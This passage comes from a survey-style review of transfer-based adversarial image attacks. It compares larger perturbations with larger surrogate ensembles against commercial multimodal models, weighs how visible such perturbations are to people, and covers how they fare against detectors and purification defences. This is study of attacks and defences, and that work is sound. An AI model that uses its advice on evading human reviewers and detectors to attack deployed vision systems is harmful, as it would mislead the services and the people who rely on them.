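| Hunyuan | 58% | 95% | 23% | 53% | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 75% | 98% | 28% | 54% | 58% | 86% |

Doubling the perturbation budget raised the average success rate over all six models from 45% to 82%. The choice of label mattered about as much. On GPT-4o, attacks using the label "car" at a budget of 16 succeeded less often than attacks using "cat" at 8. Testing only one convenient label can therefore make a model look far more or far less robust than it is.

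Liu and colleagues optimised the examples again at the larger budget, as they did in the test on downloadable models, so the table does not show how well the examples made at a budget of 8 would have worked with their perturbations doubled.

At a budget of 16, it is also less clear that the models are making a mistake. Liu and colleagues write that the original image loses its effect at this size and that the attack becomes a kind of image generation. This is an impression from looking at the results, and surely an exaggeration when values change by at most 16 out of 255. But if a person would also recognise a cat in the perturbation, a description that mentions a cat is partly correct. Some of the successes counted at 16 may then be accurate descriptions of what the attacker has drawn rather than errors of perception.

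Liu and colleagues also varied the number of encoders against these models, but only at a budget of 8, and success again rose with the size of the ensemble. They tested the budget of 16 only with all 12 encoders. Testing three or six encoders at 16 would have shown how many encoders the larger budget could replace on a commercial model. At the earlier estimate of 800 gradient evaluations per surrogate, 12 encoders take 9,600 per image, compared with 900 for the attack by Yuan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues urge researchers to use more surrogates instead of designing intricate attacks for a few, but most of the 2026 attacks are intricate designs that use few surrogates.

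OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those in the table, and several of these appear in the 2026 papers. Success rates on GPT-4o are a poor guide to success rates on GPT-5.4. Attacks have also improved, so the rates have not necessarily fallen.

Smaller tests by Yang and colleagues kept the budget at 16 and compared four fixed surrogates with four drawn from a pool of 20 at each step. On 100 photographs, drawing from the pool raised success from 40% to 52% on the multimodal model Qwen, from 39% to 50% on ChatGLM, and from 47% to 51% on Baidu's image recognition service. With so few photographs, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points and occasionally one of 12, but the larger pool did better in all three tests, as it did in the much larger tests on ImageNet networks.

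Yang and colleagues asked Qwen and ChatGLM for a one-word label and counted any change of word as a success. A change from "snail" to "slug" therefore counts as much as a change from "snail" to "teapot". This affects both attacks alike, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those of Liu and colleagues, who required the description to mention a particular object.

### What real attackers do

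Researchers choose between larger perturbations and larger ensembles because they can use gradients and must keep perturbations within a set limit. Attackers outside research probably don't usually have gradients or such a limit.

The best-known claim about attackers' use of gradients comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry to examine the gap between research and practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real-world attacker who computes gradients to craft attacks, and summarized this as "Real attackers don't compute gradients."

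*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the claim to systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. It argues that outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and were never meant to query it. The system's inputs also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. On this view, the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

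The argument about hidden gradients does not account for attacks through a surrogate. The conclusion also supports the paper's own proposal, which is to save the resources a dedicated defence would need. The restrictions on the inputs are a better argument, and they apply to amplification too. As with the Android apps, multiplying a change to a network connection may make the connection invalid.

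*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) mentions the argument that real adversaries do not use gradients and suggests that they might turn to fuzzing, which means trying many altered files and observing what the detector does. The paper models such an attacker by replacing the gradient with random choices and keeping the best candidate at each step. In its gradient-based attack, examining more candidates per step helped at first, but further increases soon helped less. Real attackers may well use their computing power for fuzzing, which involves neither a finished perturbation to enlarge nor an ensemble.

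Perturbation size matters less to many real attackers than to researchers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that real adversaries don't have to keep their changes imperceptible, and that they must get past a whole system, of which the model is only one part. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the usual definition of robustness, which considers small changes to test images, applies to deployed models. It also notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

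Enlarging a perturbation is the obvious choice for an attacker who doesn't need to hide the noise, though such an attacker may not need a gradient at all, as the random noise on the four cloud services suggests. The choice between amplification and a larger ensemble matters mainly to someone who must keep the change small, cannot try several versions on the target, and has already built at least one surrogate. Most transfer experiments fit these conditions. A careful attacker trying to get an image past both software and a human reviewer could also fit them, but none of these works reports such a case.

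They also give no example of an attacker outside research who weighed a larger perturbation against a larger ensemble. This covers only published evidence, and attackers rarely publish. The operator of a service sees only an image and a wrong label, and would find it hard to tell whether the attacker had used one surrogate or twenty, or had multiplied the perturbation at the end. Code or tools recovered from an attacker would be much better evidence.

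## Measurements of how visible and detectable larger perturbations are

Amplification saves computation, but it is worthwhile for an attacker only if the larger perturbation is not much harder to hide. How hard it is to hide depends on who or what inspects the image and on the perturbation's shape, because two perturbations with the same norm can look very different.

### Same norm, different appearance

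Perturbations with the same L2 norm can differ in how visible they are. In a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 1 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of √10,000 = 100, which nobody would see. Brightening a single pixel by 100 gives the same norm but leaves a bright dot. Even perturbations that have the same Lp norm for every p can look different. Raising all the pixels by 10 makes the image slightly lighter, while raising and lowering them by 10 in a chequerboard pattern covers it with a fine texture.

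Perceptual measures are designed to estimate how different two images look to people. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of the images and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the values that a trained neural network computes internally for each image and equals 0 when the images are identical.

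Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how much the pattern of a perturbation affects people's ability to recognise an image. They showed small images to 399 participants and asked what each image contained. For 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they made two sets of adversarial examples whose perturbations had the same L2 norm, equivalent to a root mean square deviation of about 28 on the 0–255 scale. One set started from distorted copies with a high SSIM to the original, the other from copies with a low SSIM. Participants labelled 93% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 89% of the first set and 57% of the second. With an L∞ limit of about 25, the corresponding figures were 91%, 79% and 36%.

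Participants only had to recognise the content, and a person can recognise a frog through plainly visible noise. The experiment therefore tests whether a large perturbation leaves the meaning of an image intact, as amplification must. The size of a perturbation also predicts this poorly. In a study with 349 participants, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), people still classified about 90% of handwritten digits correctly when an attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. But when a member of Sharif's team edited digits by hand to mislead people as well as the model, changing 4.5% of the pixels was enough to reduce participants' accuracy to 3%.

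SSIM also fails in some cases. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a copy with uniform noise added.

### The sizes at which people notice

Other studies asked people whether an image had been altered. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 participants judged bird photographs perturbed at L∞ limits from 1 to 8. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested portraits with added noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 altered images with the originals and rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying).

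| Images | Measure | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Altered images noticed | more than half | over 80% | – |
| Portraits | Correct answers | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| People in various poses | Mean rating, 1 to 3 | below 2 | below 2 | above 2.5 |

In both the portraits and the pose images, perturbations at a limit of 16, the usual one in transfer experiments, are easy to see. This contradicts the early assumption of Kurakin and colleagues that people would hardly notice such a change. The threshold is lower for the bird photographs, perhaps because of the study's design. Each participant saw every photograph in five versions, one unaltered and four altered, and could compare them from memory. Participants had also seen an example of strong noise beforehand and knew what to look for.

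The largest study is *Hide and Seek* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), with 1,526 responses, mostly from computer science students. It covered six image collections and 20 attacks, some of which add a visible patch instead of noise. Attacks that spread noise over the image mostly had a limit of 8. Participants noticed 62% of these when they saw the original alongside, and 49% when they saw only three other images from the same collection. They also flagged 5% of unaltered images in the first condition and 12% in the second. They noticed about 90% of patches in both conditions, although some patches changed the average pixel value much less than the noise did. The noise was harder to notice in detailed photographs than in images with a clean background.

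*Hide and Seek* also reports how well various measures predicted what people noticed. Among the noise attacks, the average absolute change per pixel value had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the detection rate, about as strong as those of SSIM (−0.77) and LPIPS (0.81). The L∞ norm's correlation was only 0.05, partly because most of these attacks shared the same L∞ limit. Chen and Vorobeychik's noise magnitude is this average absolute change, so it was a reasonable choice for comparing gradient attacks.

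The measurements in *Hide and Seek* also allow a rough estimate of how much more visible amplified perturbations would be. In experiment 7 of the paper recommending amplification, the eight-surrogate perturbations had a magnitude of 2.37. Under the straight-line model, with a cosine of 0.14 to 0.25 between the models' gradients, a single-surrogate perturbation would need a magnitude of about 4.1 to 4.8 for equal success. In *Hide and Seek*, PGD with a limit of 8 changed pixel values by 5.3 on average, so a magnitude of 2.37 corresponds to a PGD limit of about 3.6, and the amplified perturbation to a limit of 6 or 7. Most people noticed the altered birds at a limit just above 3.6 and well below 6. The comparison mixes tiny CIFAR-10 images with larger ones, and DeepFool's perturbations are more uneven than PGD's, but it suggests that amplification would make the changes easier to notice for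 anyone who looked at the images.

Visibility is mainly a problem for attacks that have to transfer, and attackers with full access to the model rarely face it. On the bird photographs, an attack with a perturbation limit of 1 reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%, and people did poorly at spotting such small changes.

### Visibility at equal success

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks with ordinary PGD on both visibility and success. All had a perturbation limit of 16, and those that used gradients used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD, and the more successful ones tended to be the most visible. The table shows four of the transfer attacks. Its root mean square (RMS) deviations are approximate, calculated from the published signal-to-noise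 ratios.

| Attack | RMS deviation | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 80% | 21% |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 86% | 31% |
| Random resizing and padding | 10.2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 99% | 37% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 15.1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 78% | 73% |
| Trained generator (CDA) | 15.7 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 99% | 82% |

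The deviations explain much of the pattern. PGD leaves many pixels short of the limit, while momentum pushes most of them close to it, so the momentum perturbation is almost 50% larger under the same L∞ limit. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to momentum may therefore come from size. Random resizing raised success on DenseNet-121 much more than momentum did, with almost no increase in size, although Zhao and colleagues gave it 250 gradient evaluations per image and the momentum attack only ten. Better transfer at the same limit therefore often comes with greater visibility, but not always. However, random resizing was considerably more visible than PGD on one other measure, which compares the statistics of whole sets of images.

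Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs and judged the generators' images to have the lowest quality, which agrees with the measurements. The winners of the 2018 untargeted track doubled the output of a generator, so they probably enlarged one of the more conspicuous kinds of perturbation. The fixed L∞ limit in contest rules does not measure how conspicuous a perturbation is.

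An attacker could use a stronger attack to make the perturbation smaller, so attacks should be compared at equal success rates rather than at a fixed perturbation limit. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) varies the limit from 2 to 32 and plots success against eight measures of visibility. At equal success, the perturbations from attacks that transfer better tend to be less visible because they can be smaller. This supports generating new examples in principle, but the stronger attacks in these experiments improve on the weaker ones by means other than adding surrogate models.

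Enlarging the perturbation without improving the attack is expensive by comparison. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports results for a conventional attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Its success rate was 5% at a limit of 4, 15% at 8 and 43% at 16, while SSIM fell from 0.86 to 0.79 and then to 0.60. The last doubling gained the most but also did the most damage. (SSIM values are comparable only within a study. For PGD with a limit of 8, *Hide and Seek* gives 0.96.)

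*Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) proposes averaging several adversarial examples of the same image, which cancels changes that vary from one example to another. The average transfers better than a single example and also looks cleaner on four measures. If a perturbation is split into common and private parts, averaging removes private parts, which makes the perturbation smaller and better aimed, whereas amplification enlarges both parts equally.

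Perturbing each image only as much as needed, as HORNET does, can also make an attack much less visible. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) compared attacks that query the target. At one setting, three of them each succeeded on 99.8% of face pairs, but viewers, judged by majority vote, correctly told altered from unaltered faces in 54%, 60% and 97% of cases. The third attack used the full perturbation budget on every image, while the other two stopped as soon as they succeeded. For one of the attacks that stopped early, raising the limit from 25 to 50 did not improve the success rate, which was already 100%, but viewers' accuracy rose from 68% to 82%.

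These viewers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where *Hide and Seek* reports getting almost random answers, even to pairs of completely different images. Taking the majority of 11 answers probably helped, since viewers were unlikely to be right in 97% of cases by guessing. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because each figure is based on 100 images.

### The look of an ensemble's perturbations

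A perturbation computed on a large ensemble may be noticeable for a reason that norms don't measure. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues saw perturbations look more like the target object as the ensemble grew. This could be a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because viewers may dismiss faint grain as noise from a cheap camera but look twice at the outline of a cat in a street photograph.

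The resemblance weakens the claim that regeneration is less conspicuous but does not refute it. Liu and colleagues judged the resemblance from isolated perturbations, and at a limit of 8 the object may be hard to see once the perturbation is added to the photograph. Their attacks were also targeted. An untargeted attack has no chosen object, so its perturbations may stay closer to noise however many surrogates it uses. A fair comparison would also use a single-surrogate perturbation with the same success rate as the ensemble's, which would have to be considerably larger. Amplifying the ensemble's perturbation, however, would make the object clearer along with the rest of the perturbation.

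The usual measures might miss such a change. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attack with an adversarially trained surrogate had a better SSIM than PGD, which they attribute to its smooth perturbations. Yet its RMS deviation was 50% larger than PGD's, and it was among the most visible attacks by a measure of colour difference. A faint, smooth picture of an object could score equally well on SSIM. The obvious test is to show people both kinds of perturbation at equal success rates and ask which images have been altered, but no one appears to have published one.

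### Automatic detection and purification

Software can also look for perturbations. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, and it identified the generators' images perfectly. The task did not include separating altered images from unaltered ones, but attacks with such distinctive patterns would probably not be hard to detect. Amplifying a perturbation makes its pattern stronger against the same background.

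The risk of detection could grow quickly with perturbation size. Suppose a detector computes a score for each image, the scores are normally distributed, and the detector flags the 5% of ordinary images with the highest scores. If a perturbation raises an image's score by one standard deviation, the detector catches 26% of the altered images. If the detector is linear, doubling the perturbation doubles the shift, and the detector catches 64%. Tripling the perturbation raises this to 91%. Real detectors are not linear, and Zhao and colleagues' results at a single perturbation size do not show how closely real detectors match these figures.

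Perturbation size has a less regular effect on purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then cleans it with an image generator, while NRP is a network trained to undo perturbations. PGD succeeded on 79% of images against NRP but on only 13% against DiffPure, not much above the 8% that DiffPure's classifier gets wrong anyway. The momentum attack, which makes larger perturbations, did better against DiffPure (21%) but worse against NRP (49%). The CDA generator reached 62% against DiffPure and 4% against NRP. Zhao and colleagues explain that each defence removes the kind of pattern it was built for, which is fine-grained noise for DiffPure and smoother, more object-like patterns for NRP. A larger perturbation can therefore be easier to remove if it has the kind of pattern the defence was built for.

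If ensemble perturbations become more object-like, NRP might remove them more easily and DiffPure less easily. The DiffPure prediction fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose larger ensembles did better against DiffPure with the perturbation limit fixed at 8. Larger ensembles also improved the attack by more than 70% against the guided denoiser that won the 2017 contest. Adding surrogate models can thus get an attack past purification without enlarging the perturbation.

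Perturbation size matters more against simple preprocessing defences. Zhao and colleagues note that these work against much smaller perturbations but do little at a limit of 16. The two-bit defence of 2018 is an extreme version of one of these defences. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks also falls faster as perturbations grow. In the study with the bird photographs, one such network classified 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80%, 76%, 66% and 46% at perturbation limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Those attacks used full access to the network, so a transferred perturbation would reduce accuracy less at each size.

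### Who looks at the image

If no person sees the image, the attacker doesn't need to keep the perturbation invisible. An automatic filter may accept an obviously noisy photograph, so the attacker can amplify the perturbation until a detector flags the image or its content becomes unrecognizable. Computing a new perturbation on more surrogate models then makes sense mainly if amplification no longer raises the success rate, as in the targeted attacks of 2018.

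Enlarging a perturbation considerably raises the risk of detection when a human reviewer has the original for comparison, as the owner of a collection does when checking it for tampering. Participants in *Hide and Seek* needed a median of only 91 seconds to compare 20 pairs. Most reviewers have no original, and few of the images they see are adversarial. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a reviewer who catches 49% of them and wrongly flags 12% of the rest will flag about 250 ordinary images for each adversarial one caught, which few organisations would tolerate for long. Participants also probably noticed smaller perturbations than a busy moderator would, because they knew they were looking for alterations, while a moderator is checking for violence or nudity.

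People who alter their own photographs to defeat face recognition have a different reason to keep the perturbation small, which is that they want the picture to still look good. A rating of "perceptible and annoying" is a problem for them even if no reviewer or detector ever examines the image. Spending a few more seconds of computing per photograph would usually be better than accepting a more visible perturbation.
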